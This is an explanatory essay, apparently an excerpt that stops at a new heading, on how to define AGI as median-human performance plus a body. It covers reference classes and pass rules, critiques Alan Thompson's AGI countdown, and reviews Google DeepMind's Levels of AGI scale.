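# Defining AGI as median-human performance plus a physical body

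## What a definition of AGI has to fix before it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI systems, by contrast, each do one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Several AI companies say AGI is their goal. Melanie Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that large companies and governments make important decisions based on what they expect AGI to bring, while researchers still dispute what the term means and whether it is coherent.

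Some definitions count a machine as AGI when it performs as well as a median human and can also act in the physical world through a body. Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, uses a version of this definition in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, his running tally of progress. Median-human performance on a task is the level that half the people in the comparison exceed and half fall short of. Having a body, or embodiment, means controlling a physical machine, usually a robot, that senses and acts on its surroundings. The definition leaves several details open, and it can't be tested until someone specifies them.

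### Concept, operational definition, evidence

Suppose a woman wants a certificate that she can cook as well as an average adult. Everybody's rough idea of what cooking well means is the concept. An examining board might require her to prepare six named dishes in its kitchen within three hours and match the median score of a hundred adults who sat the same exam. That is an operational definition, which states the tests and pass marks so that people who disagree about the concept can still agree about the result. The judges' marks are the evidence. The dishes may be badly chosen even if the judges mark accurately, and a judge who is related to her may mark unfairly even if the dishes are well chosen.

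Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI should work the way social scientists have worked for decades with contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a framework with four levels. The first, the "background concept", is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The second, the "systematized concept", is one explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The third is the measurement instruments, including the scoring rules and the procedure for combining scores, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. The second and third levels together make up an operational definition.

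The main benefit of keeping the levels apart is that it separates conceptual disagreements from operational ones. Whether AGI needs a body is a conceptual question, and people with no technical training can reasonably take part in debating it. Someone who fully agrees that it does could still deny that one robot making coffee in one unfamiliar kitchen is enough to show the requirement is met, which is an operational question.

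Test results are also harder to interpret when the candidate is a machine. A written exam about cooking works reasonably well for people, because most people who can explain why a hollandaise splits have made a few. A language model can answer the same questions without ever having cooked. Mitchell made this point about the SAT and the bar exam in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, where she said that a machine's score does not have the same implications as a person's. The problem is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators have to establish validity again each time they use a test in a new context, and giving machines an exam designed for people is a large change of context.

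Test makers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. More than half of the benchmarks reviewed had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and the makers of slightly under half reported no validation of any kind.

### The five choices

Anyone who defines AGI has to settle the same five matters that the cooking board must settle before it can issue a certificate.

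The definition needs a reference class, the group of people whose performance sets the standard. "Average adult" could mean everyone over eighteen, including people who rarely cook, or only adults who cook for a household every day. The second group's median would be much higher, so a candidate might pass against the first group and fail against the second with the same dinner. Published AGI definitions also vary in their reference class. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels compares machines with unskilled people at one level and with skilled people at the levels above.

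The definition must also specify a set of tasks and the wider field they represent, since any list is only a sample. A cooking test of omelettes, rice and roast chicken is reasonable, for example, but it leaves out baking, shopping and noticing that the milk has gone bad. Scientific American noted that the Google DeepMind proposal did not specify the tasks for judging a system, or how many a system must manage to count as general rather than narrow.

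The conditions of comparison are easier to overlook and can matter as much. A cooking test has to specify whether the candidate uses her own kitchen or a strange one, whether she may use a recipe or take hints from a friend, and whether the board counts her first attempt or her best of five. For an AI model, many of these conditions depend on the harness, the software that gives the model the task, its tools and its earlier work during a test. For example, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

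The board then needs a rule for deciding from the marks whether a candidate passes. A candidate who makes excellent soup but burns all her meat may pass if the board averages her marks, but she will fail if every dish has to reach the median. A more lenient board might certify anyone who has cooked one decent dinner.

Last, the board must decide whether physical performance counts. This is part of choosing the task set, but it deserves separate treatment because, for AGI, it brings in robotics, a second technology that progresses at its own rate. A cook has to get food onto a plate, but a candidate who cannot use her hands could direct an assistant who does exactly what she tells him. One board might certify her because the skill is knowing what to do. Another might refuse because it certifies cooks, and she has shown that she can instruct one. People who include a body in the definition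 of AGI agree with the second board.

Short definitions leave many of these matters open. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even complicated projects that take months. The table compares both with the one-sentence median-human definition.

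| Choice | OpenAI's charter | METR | Median human plus a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | "Humans", not specified | Experts | The median human, of an unstated population |
| Task set | Economically valuable work | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Not specified |
| Conditions | High autonomy; otherwise open | Automation; otherwise open | Not specified |
| Pass rule | "Most" of the work | The vast majority of the work | Not specified |
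| Physical tasks | Not specified | Excluded | Required |

When a definition of AGI leaves a detail unspecified, whoever builds the test chooses it, usually without saying so, and outsiders have to work out the choice from the scoring code. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly objects that AGI definitions present the matter as technical while making choices that depend on values. The choice of reference class is an example, because it determines which people count as the standard for everyone.

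### How the physical tasks dropped out

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare and tell jokes, and also grease a car and have a fight. Under a later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine would count as AGI if it could enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

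The term "artificial general intelligence" seems to have two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book about AI at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, *Real AI*, was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* and adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He also concedes that "general" is an awkward word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

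Mitchell describes the term AGI as a reaction to the narrowing of the field in the 1990s, when projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, drew attention to single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, took the term as a slight against everyone with more limited aims. According to Mitchell, the common definitions later dropped physical tasks, once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from 2025, describes much the same narrowing and adds a further step, to only the "economically valuable" part of what people do at a computer.

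Both accounts need some qualification. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, which fits neither Gubrud's paper nor Goertzel's recollection. The earliest written definitions of AGI are also vaguer about bodies than the story suggests. Gubrud wrote of systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. That includes factory work, but he described the human contribution as intelligence and did not mention manual skill. Goertzel and Pennachin called AGI "a software program" in a passage that the policy researcher Helen Toner includes in a list of rival definitions. So the claim that AGI once included physical work fits the old ambitions of AI research, such as Minsky's list, better than it fits the first texts to use the term.

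### Moravec's paradox

The usual explanation for why robotics lagged is Moravec's paradox, which in its popular form is the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares two tasks. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

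Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and very little time to refine abstract thought, so the older skills are harder to reproduce. Erdil adds that this surprises us because we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the rest, and people differ little in skills that evolution has heavily refined. Mathematical research looks hard because a few people are far better at it than everyone else, while walking across a cluttered room looks easy because nearly everyone does it well.

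If Erdil is right, a median-human standard is harder to meet in some tasks than in others. In chess or mathematics, the median adult is far below the best, so a machine can pass the median early. In handling everyday objects, the median adult is already close to the best that people can do, so a machine would need nearly that level of skill to match the median. Adding a body to a median-human definition would therefore add the tasks where the median is hardest to reach.

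A serious objection to relying on Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A fair test would sample tasks of all kinds and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the tasks that remain are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. He also notes that people used to cite computer vision as a standard example, until deep learning transformed it around 2012 and 2013. His argument seems right as a warning against forecasting from the paradox, since the paradox gives no ground for assuming that robots will stay clumsy. It weakens the historical point less, because machines did become strong at formal reasoning long before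 they could fold laundry.

### Why small differences in wording began to matter

For most of the term's history, people could use "AGI" without defining it precisely. According to Toner, this no longer works because AI systems are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so they can meet different definitions years apart. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the common definitions at about the same time.

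Suppose an exam has five parts, and the median adult scores 50 on each. A machine that scores 40 on every part fails under any sensible pass rule, and one that scores 60 on every part passes, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. But the choice does matter for a machine that scores 95, 95, 90, 80 and 5. It passes if the rule uses the average, which is 73, or requires beating the median adult on a majority of parts. It fails if every part must reach the median. If the 5 is for the physical part, removing physical tasks from the definition would let the same machine pass under that rule too.

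The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2024, in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*, that the differences between definitions hardly mattered when AGI was far off but matter more as it gets closer. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks current systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. The disagreements that Musser reported in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, support her view. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate, so by his reasoning AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, does not call today's models AGI because they have to take in the whole internet to learn what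 they know. Both are judging the same kind of machine, but Agüera y Arcas asks how wide its range of tasks is, and Bach adds a condition about how it learned. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI declared that same month that AGI had arrived or was arriving, but AGI Society noted that they named no definition.

Toner would drop the term "AGI" and talk about particular milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as humans. That would stop people from using one word for several different events. But as with AGI, someone would still have to specify which humans the second milestone refers to, what the AI must adapt to, and how much practice is allowed.

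## Alan Thompson's countdown to AGI

Since 2020, Alan Thompson has tracked progress towards AGI that performs at the level of a median human and has a physical body. He studied computer science and psychology, chaired a Mensa committee on gifted families, and moved back into AI when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. On his web page, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, he gives a percentage for how close machines have come and lists, with dates, the events that changed it. The percentage had reached 99% by September 2026.

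Thompson also sells talks and advice to companies and governments, and he says his paid newsletter, *The Memo*, has more than 10,000 full subscribers (Thompson, 2026). Issues open with the latest AGI percentage. He therefore has a commercial interest in people following the number, although it isn't obvious whether that interest favours a higher or lower figure. Many of his entries are good evidence of what he means by AGI but weak evidence of what robots can do, because they rest on announcements and videos from the companies that built the machines.

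### Three wordings, three standards

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* gives three definitions of AGI within a few lines. One is "a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human", to which Thompson adds the ability to act on the physical world through a body. Another is a machine that understands the world "as well as—or better than—any human, in practically every field", again with a body. The short version is a machine that is "as good or better than a human in every aspect".

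Suppose a machine is slightly better than the median adult at everything, from arithmetic to smelling smoke. It meets the median wording, and also the "every aspect" wording if "a human" means a typical one. But it falls far short of the standard of being as good as any human in practically every field, because in each field almost half of all people are still better.

Suppose a machine outperforms every living specialist but has no sense of smell. It meets the "any human" wording, because "practically" allows for an exception, but it fails the "every aspect" wording. Thompson doesn't say whether great strength in other areas can make up for a missing sense, so it's unclear whether the machine performs at the level of a median human.

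The "any human" wording causes the most trouble because it can make AGI harder to reach than artificial superintelligence (ASI), the stage beyond it. Thompson defines ASI as the level of "an expert human in practically any field". A machine that matched competent cardiologists, engineers, translators and other professionals would be superintelligent by that definition, but it would fall short of AGI under the "any human" wording because the best cardiologist would beat it.

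The fairest reading of Thompson's countdown is that it tracks progress towards median-human performance plus a physical body. In October 2025 he wrote that AGI had always been about median capabilities and that expert performance belongs to artificial superintelligence (ASI). When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he left the countdown's percentage unchanged until he saw more "average human-like capabilities".

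### The median human and her checklist

Unlike most people who invoke the median human, Thompson describes one. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* suggests that the median human of 2024–2025 may be a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager, or in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime and can hold about seven items in working memory. Her IQ is about 100, and she would score about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college admission test. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house.

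This describes a typical person rather than a strict median. Nationalities have no median because, unlike SAT scores, they can't be ranked from lowest to highest. The figures also come from different populations, since 1050 is roughly the midpoint among people who take the SAT, and few Indian farm workers take it. Still, the description is specific enough for critics to dispute. They can object that the standard is too low because the median adult does more than make coffee, or question whether it is too high by asking how many adults have ever assembled a wardrobe.

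Thompson turns the portrait into a checklist of fifteen abilities. Seven are cognitive, such as speaking two languages and reaching the median SAT score. Six are the senses of sight, hearing, taste, touch, smell and proprioception (awareness of where one's body parts are). The last two are the coffee and furniture tasks, which the machine must do autonomously and without pre-programming. The columns cover GPT-4, Google's Gemini, a combined "LLM + Robot" (large language model plus robot) for 2024, and the years 2025 and 2026, so the ticks don't all describe one machine.

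The checklist and the portrait don't quite match. One cognitive row requires truthfulness "without confabulation or hallucination", which the portrait does not. The median human would probably fail this condition, since people often misremember and fill gaps with guesses. The checklist also has no row for adaptive learning, meaning learning that continues after a system's initial training. By September 2026, Thompson was naming this as one of the main things still missing.

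### How the percentage rose

The log begins with 10% for all the foundational work of the 20th century, including that of Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky. The table shows some of Thompson's later increases and the event that prompted each one.

| Date | Countdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | Google's Transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
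| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| June 2023 | 50% | A Harvard method for making language models more truthful |
| December 2023 | 64% | A DeepMind system that found a new result in mathematics |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's reasoning model o3 |
| April 2025 | 94% | An update to NEO, a humanoid robot for the home made by 1X |
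| January 2026 | 97% | A plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to put Gemini models into Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's models for controlling humanoids |

The countdown still stood at 64% in January 2024, when Thompson logged a robot from the company Figure making coffee, and it has stood at 99% since September 2026. Thompson marks many entries as information only, leaving the percentage unchanged, and he logged several robot systems in the first half of 2026 while it stayed at 97%.

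The January 2026 entry is the weakest in the table. Thompson added a point because two companies said they aimed to combine their technologies, but a plan without results should not count toward a median-human test.

### What one point measures

Thompson publishes no formula for the percentage. In the August 2026 issue of his newsletter, he reported revising it to 98% "based on this achievement", meaning Gemini Robotics 2, but did not explain why the achievement was worth one point rather than three. For superintelligence, he instead uses a list, *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, and marks each of its fifty items as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved, so readers can dispute an item and recount. In July 2026, he gave the tally as 2 out of 50.

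They can't do the same with the AGI figure, because it doesn't come from the checklist of fifteen abilities. Taste has no tick in any year, so if every row counted equally, a machine could have reached at most 14 out of 15, or 93%. The countdown passed 93% in April 2025.

The page does tie three stretches of the scale to particular abilities. Around 50%, models should be helpful, honest and harmless, with an emphasis on truthfulness. Around 60%, a language model should be running a body that can move and handle things. Around 80%, a machine should pass the coffee test associated with Steve Wozniak. These would be useful markers if the countdown had passed them when machines acquired the abilities, but the log shows a looser connection:

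- The countdown reached 50% when researchers published a technique for improving truthfulness. The problem remained long afterwards. In February 2025, with the figure at 90%, Thompson recorded that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 0.19 on a test designed to provoke false statements about people.
- Thompson wrote in March 2023 that the countdown required physical embodiment to get to 60%. He had logged some robots run by language models by the end of that year, but the step from 56% to 61% came with Gemini Ultra, a model that handles text, images, audio and video and has no body.
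- The step past 80% came in September 2024 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, as it stood in March 2025, also has an entry from September 2024 in which NEO makes filter coffee in a strange house. Thompson put a question mark after the words "navigate available tools" and gave the robot no points.

Another difficulty is that the Gemini Ultra entry counts a gain above the human median as progress towards AGI. Thompson justified the entry partly by the model's score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. He gives the average human score as 34.5% and the expert score as 89.8%. GPT-4 had already passed the median by scoring 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's new ability to handle sound and video may account for some of the entry's five points. But Thompson put the exam result first, and by his own definitions a machine overtaking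 experts is progress towards ASI.

Other increases have the same problem. Thompson raised the figure for a new mathematical discovery, for olympiad geometry and for an AI-written scientific paper that passed peer review. The woman in his portrait can do none of these things. He might reply that such feats are signs of general reasoning, which an average person also has. That is a reasonable argument for treating them as indirect evidence, but he would need to explain how much an expert feat shows about ordinary competence, since a machine can win at olympiad geometry and still be unable to do a household task such as finding the coffee filters.

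The steps also vary in size without explanation. Thompson raised the countdown by eight points for Gato, four for o3 and one for whole-body control of a humanoid. The figure rose by 40 points between March 2023 and December 2024, then by 11 over the next 21 months, to September 2026. Progress by this measure may have slowed because physical skills are harder, or Thompson may have used up most of the numbers below 100. The percentages alone cannot show which explanation is right.

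The countdown is best read as an ordering. Thompson thinks machines were closer to AGI in September 2026 than in April 2025, and closer in April 2025 than in June 2023. The gaps between the percentages have no fixed meaning, so 99% doesn't imply that machines can do 99% of what a median human does, or that 1% of the work or the time remains.

### Fitting a curve to the countdown

Some of Thompson's readers treated the distances between his percentages as meaningful. They fitted curves to his dates and percentages to estimate when the countdown would reach 100%, and he posted their results on the page. In June 2023 Dennis Xiloj gave the figures to GPT-4, which returned 18 July 2025. Xiloj repeated this that December and got an earlier date. Two other readers got later dates, one by fitting a polynomial.

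| Fit made in | Predicted date of 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 (polynomial) | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | July 2026 | 97%, then 98% |
| December 2023 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

July 2025 was a natural prediction at the time. Thompson's countdown rose from 50% in June 2023 to 64% in January 2024, an average of two points a month. At that rate, the remaining 36 points would take 18 months, so a straight-line projection also gives July 2025. The rise then slowed, and by the predicted day the countdown was still six points short of 100%.

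The fit made in December 2023 had the most data and missed by the widest margin, probably because the countdown had jumped from 56% to 64% that month and made the curve steeper. Thompson decides how many points an event is worth, so the fits were using his past decisions to predict his future ones. They contain no information about motors, hands or training data except what he had already put into the score. The polynomial looks best, at one point off, but that isn't much of a success, because a score that only goes up and has a ceiling of 100 will eventually be close to 100.

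### The last one per cent

Thompson's condition for declaring 100% has changed several times. In February 2025, after reports that Meta was planning humanoid robots, he wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) were combined with humanoid bodies. That same month he logged Helix, a model that controls Figure's humanoids, but moved the countdown only to 90%. Either he meant something more demanding than he wrote, or he changed the condition later.

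By July 2026, Thompson's condition was a specific task, assembling IKEA furniture. He reasoned that the core motions of assembly are screwing, inserting parts precisely and reaching to the floor or a shelf. He did not consider the test passed, because the new Google DeepMind system screwed in a light bulb on only 36% of attempts, below "median human reliability". In September he named embodiment, adaptive learning and sensory grounding as the remaining gaps and again required the reliability of an average human for multi-step assembly, but in October he required only a single demonstration.

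The change from reliability to a demonstration matters a great deal for a task with many steps. If a bookcase takes 20 steps, a robot completes each one 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish the bookcase about 36% of the time (0.95^20). That is too unreliable to meet the September condition. But if its makers film ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, so the same robot would almost certainly meet the October condition.

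Everyone can tell when a single demonstration has happened, but testing for average-human reliability requires somebody to measure how often average humans succeed, and on what tasks. Thompson gives no such rate for furniture. His checklist row is only "Can assemble IKEA furniture", which assembling a stool would satisfy as well as assembling a wardrobe. Reliability still fits his definition better than a single demonstration does, because people who can assemble furniture can usually do it again, and a machine that managed it only once would not be performing at their level.

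As of 25 November 2026, the checklist in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* had a tick for IKEA assembly in its 2026 column, but the task was still open in the log. Touch, which the checklist defines as detecting temperature, texture and pressure, also had a tick, even though Thompson listed temperature and texture in November among the things still to come.

The 2026 column may be a forecast. The earlier columns name a system or a type of system, whereas the 2025 and 2026 columns give only the year, as one would expect if Thompson had added them in advance. That would remove both contradictions, because a tick would mean that he expected the ability within the year. But nothing on the page labels the column as a forecast, and a reader who takes it for a record will conclude that a robot has already passed the last physical test. If it is a forecast, the checklist also can't be evidence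 for the 99%.

### The case for the countdown, and its critics

Despite these faults, Thompson, unlike most people who talk about AGI, has published his criteria, dated his judgements and linked each one to a source, so anyone who thinks o3 deserved one point instead of four can point to the entry. He also seems to have left his old scores unchanged. The percentages in the March 2025 copy match those on the page in late 2026, although he has since removed at least one unscored entry, about a rumoured OpenAI project called Q*.

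He has also passed up several chances to announce AGI. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he kept the countdown at 94%. In September 2026, after a new result on a reasoning test called SimpleBench, he concluded that no public text-only benchmark remained on which average people reliably beat the best models, but he kept the countdown at 98%. He didn't change the figure for GPT-6 Astra either, and when prominent people declared that AGI had arrived, he logged their statements as information only. The requirement for a body therefore matters a great deal in his definition. Without it, by his own account, current models would need little except adaptive learning to match the median human.

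Detailed criticism of the countdown is hard to find. Thompson published and answered one reader's objection that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on moving his body. More often, other writers just repeat the number. The newsletter Dylan Curious reported that the world was 94% of the way to AGI according to "a former OpenAI safety researcher", but Thompson's account of his own career does not mention that job.

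In the section of the page headed "AGI expert critique", Thompson attacks a definition of AGI from an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They proposed scoring AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Thompson objects that this moves the target from the median person to an expert, relies on a disputed theory and leaves out the body. He also accuses the paper of bias because its authors included a long-standing critic of AI.

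Thompson's complaint about the authors has no bearing on whether their scores are right. His claim that AGI "has always been about median capabilities" is historically wrong, since neither Gubrud's 1997 definition nor OpenAI's charter mentions a median. His objection to the theory is stronger, because if psychologists disagree about how human abilities divide up, a score based on one division is open to the same dispute. However, Thompson states no theory for his own fifteen rows.

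Thompson also compared his scores with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%. He had given 48% at GPT-4's release and 88% at the release of o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5. He attributed their lower figures to a flawed definition. A more demanding human standard would lower a model's score, but Thompson also requires a body, which none of these models has, and that should have lowered his own figures. Without a formula, nobody can work out how much of the difference comes from the choice of human standard and how much from the way he awards points.

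## Which humans set the median

A group's median on a task is a score *m* such that at least half the group scores *m* or lower and at least half scores *m* or higher. This median changes with the group and the task, so "the median human" has no score until someone names both.

The choice of which people to count changes the median greatly for specialised skills but very little for skills that nearly everyone has. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 can write a short working program, and 20 of those program for a living. If everyone counts, the median adult cannot program. If only the 100 count, the median programmer is better than about 95% of the town. If only the professionals count, and they are the best 20, the median is better than about 99%. But if 960 adults can fold a shirt, the median among them is better than about 52% of the town, so it makes almost no difference whether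 the other 40 count.

### The objection that "human-level" names no fixed standard

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves the humans, the tasks and the conditions unstated. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI, because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way of combining abilities or budget of time and resources. Majumdar adds that people aren't general in any formal sense, since they are good at the tasks their surroundings have trained them for and very bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic.

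Majumdar instead treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to four things. This is written AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *A* is the system, *T* a family of tasks, *μ* the probability that each task comes up, *Π* the measure of performance and *B* the budget of computing power, time, practice and tools. If any of the four is missing, the claim that *A* is AGI is undefined rather than false.

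Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison. That is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but it is a reason to specify whose performance counts. "Earns more than the median Norwegian" is also a sociological comparison, and anyone with the tax records can check it. A tester could name a population, measure its median on each task in *T*, and use those scores as the pass marks. The point about human limits is a weaker objection, because a median-human definition requires a machine to match people, without assuming that people can do everything.

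The median also depends on when the population is measured. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that education and technology make people more capable, which moves the human threshold. In the extreme case, people could reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The paper avoids this problem by placing AGI at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans.

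### The groups that published definitions use

"Today's humans" is the widest group available. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls the whole world population an ideal reference but concedes that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. "Human-level" may therefore be easier for a machine to reach when the comparison is with everyone than with a sample of healthy, educated people. A world sample also draws heavily on large countries such as India and China, so it may not reflect what people in small countries know.

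Narrowing the group to educated people doesn't raise every standard. The same paper suggests that students who take PISA, the international school tests, might be well above the world average in metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) but below it in customary knowledge.

Two recent proposals narrow the group by education. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson criticizes, uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Google DeepMind's older scale of AGI levels includes only adults who have the skill in question.

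Forecasting surveys often use jobs as the measure instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives one common wording, in which a machine can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Taken literally, this sets almost no standard for many professions, since a typical human can't set a broken bone or land an aircraft. The phrase presumably refers to a typical member of the profession, and other surveys do compare machines with workers. The same overview includes a still higher standard, top-human-expert-dominating AI, which requires a system to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

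The table sets the main groups side by side. Its last two columns are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Reference class | Example | Median at programming | Median at folding clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | *From AGI to ASI* | Nil | High |
| Adults with upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | Nil or close to it | High |
| Well-educated adults | *A Definition of AGI* | Low | High |
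| Adults who have the skill | Google DeepMind's levels | Solid working skill | High |
| People paid for the task | Forecasting surveys | Professional | High, and faster |

A test's human baseline can also come from a narrower group than its description suggests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public try each environment in the benchmark. The human baseline for each level is the "upper-median" performer among only the people who completed it, ranked by how few actions they took. With four or five completions, that is the person in third place. That person did better than seven of the ten people who tried, and if only four finished, the median of all ten is a failure to finish. The benchmark includes only environments that were easy for people, which limits the effect of leaving out those who didn't finish.

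Naming a demanding group isn't enough if the rest of the definition is loose. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition, the source of the well-educated adult standard, because that definition covers a whole profile of abilities and the models had severe gaps in long-term memory. The claim used that definition's human standard without its list of abilities. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

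### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both the range of its abilities and their quality. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. Demonstrating the abilities should be enough, without deploying the system. The tasks should resemble ones people value in real life. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

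The resulting scale rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has the highest performance rating because it beats every human scientist at that task, but it has no generality because it does only that task. ChatGPT could attempt almost any written task in 2023 but did most of them no better than an unskilled person. The examples below come from the paper, and their ratings are approximate.

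| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
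| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. The mathematics rating is now out of date. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, Benjamin Todd considers models expert-level at mathematical questions with known answers, although he agrees that they fall short of Competent AGI overall.

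Level 2, which Morris and colleagues think best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, uses the median of adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, a tester would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids a median of zero, but someone still has to decide who counts as having a skill. In the invented town, counting everyone who can write a short program puts the standard at the 95th percentile of all adults, while counting only professionals puts it at the 99th.

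Morris and colleagues depart from the rule when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That comparison includes people who haven't drawn since primary school, so it doesn't show that DALL-E 2 reaches the 90th percentile of people who can draw. DALL-E 2 may still have deserved the rating.

The scale is less precise about generality than about performance. Its table of levels has only two columns, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in steps. As Scientific American noted, Morris and colleagues also don't set the share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They write that passing "the majority" of a future benchmark could be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. A system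 that passes 60 out of 100 tasks could therefore count as general under the first statement but not the second.

### When the median is nil

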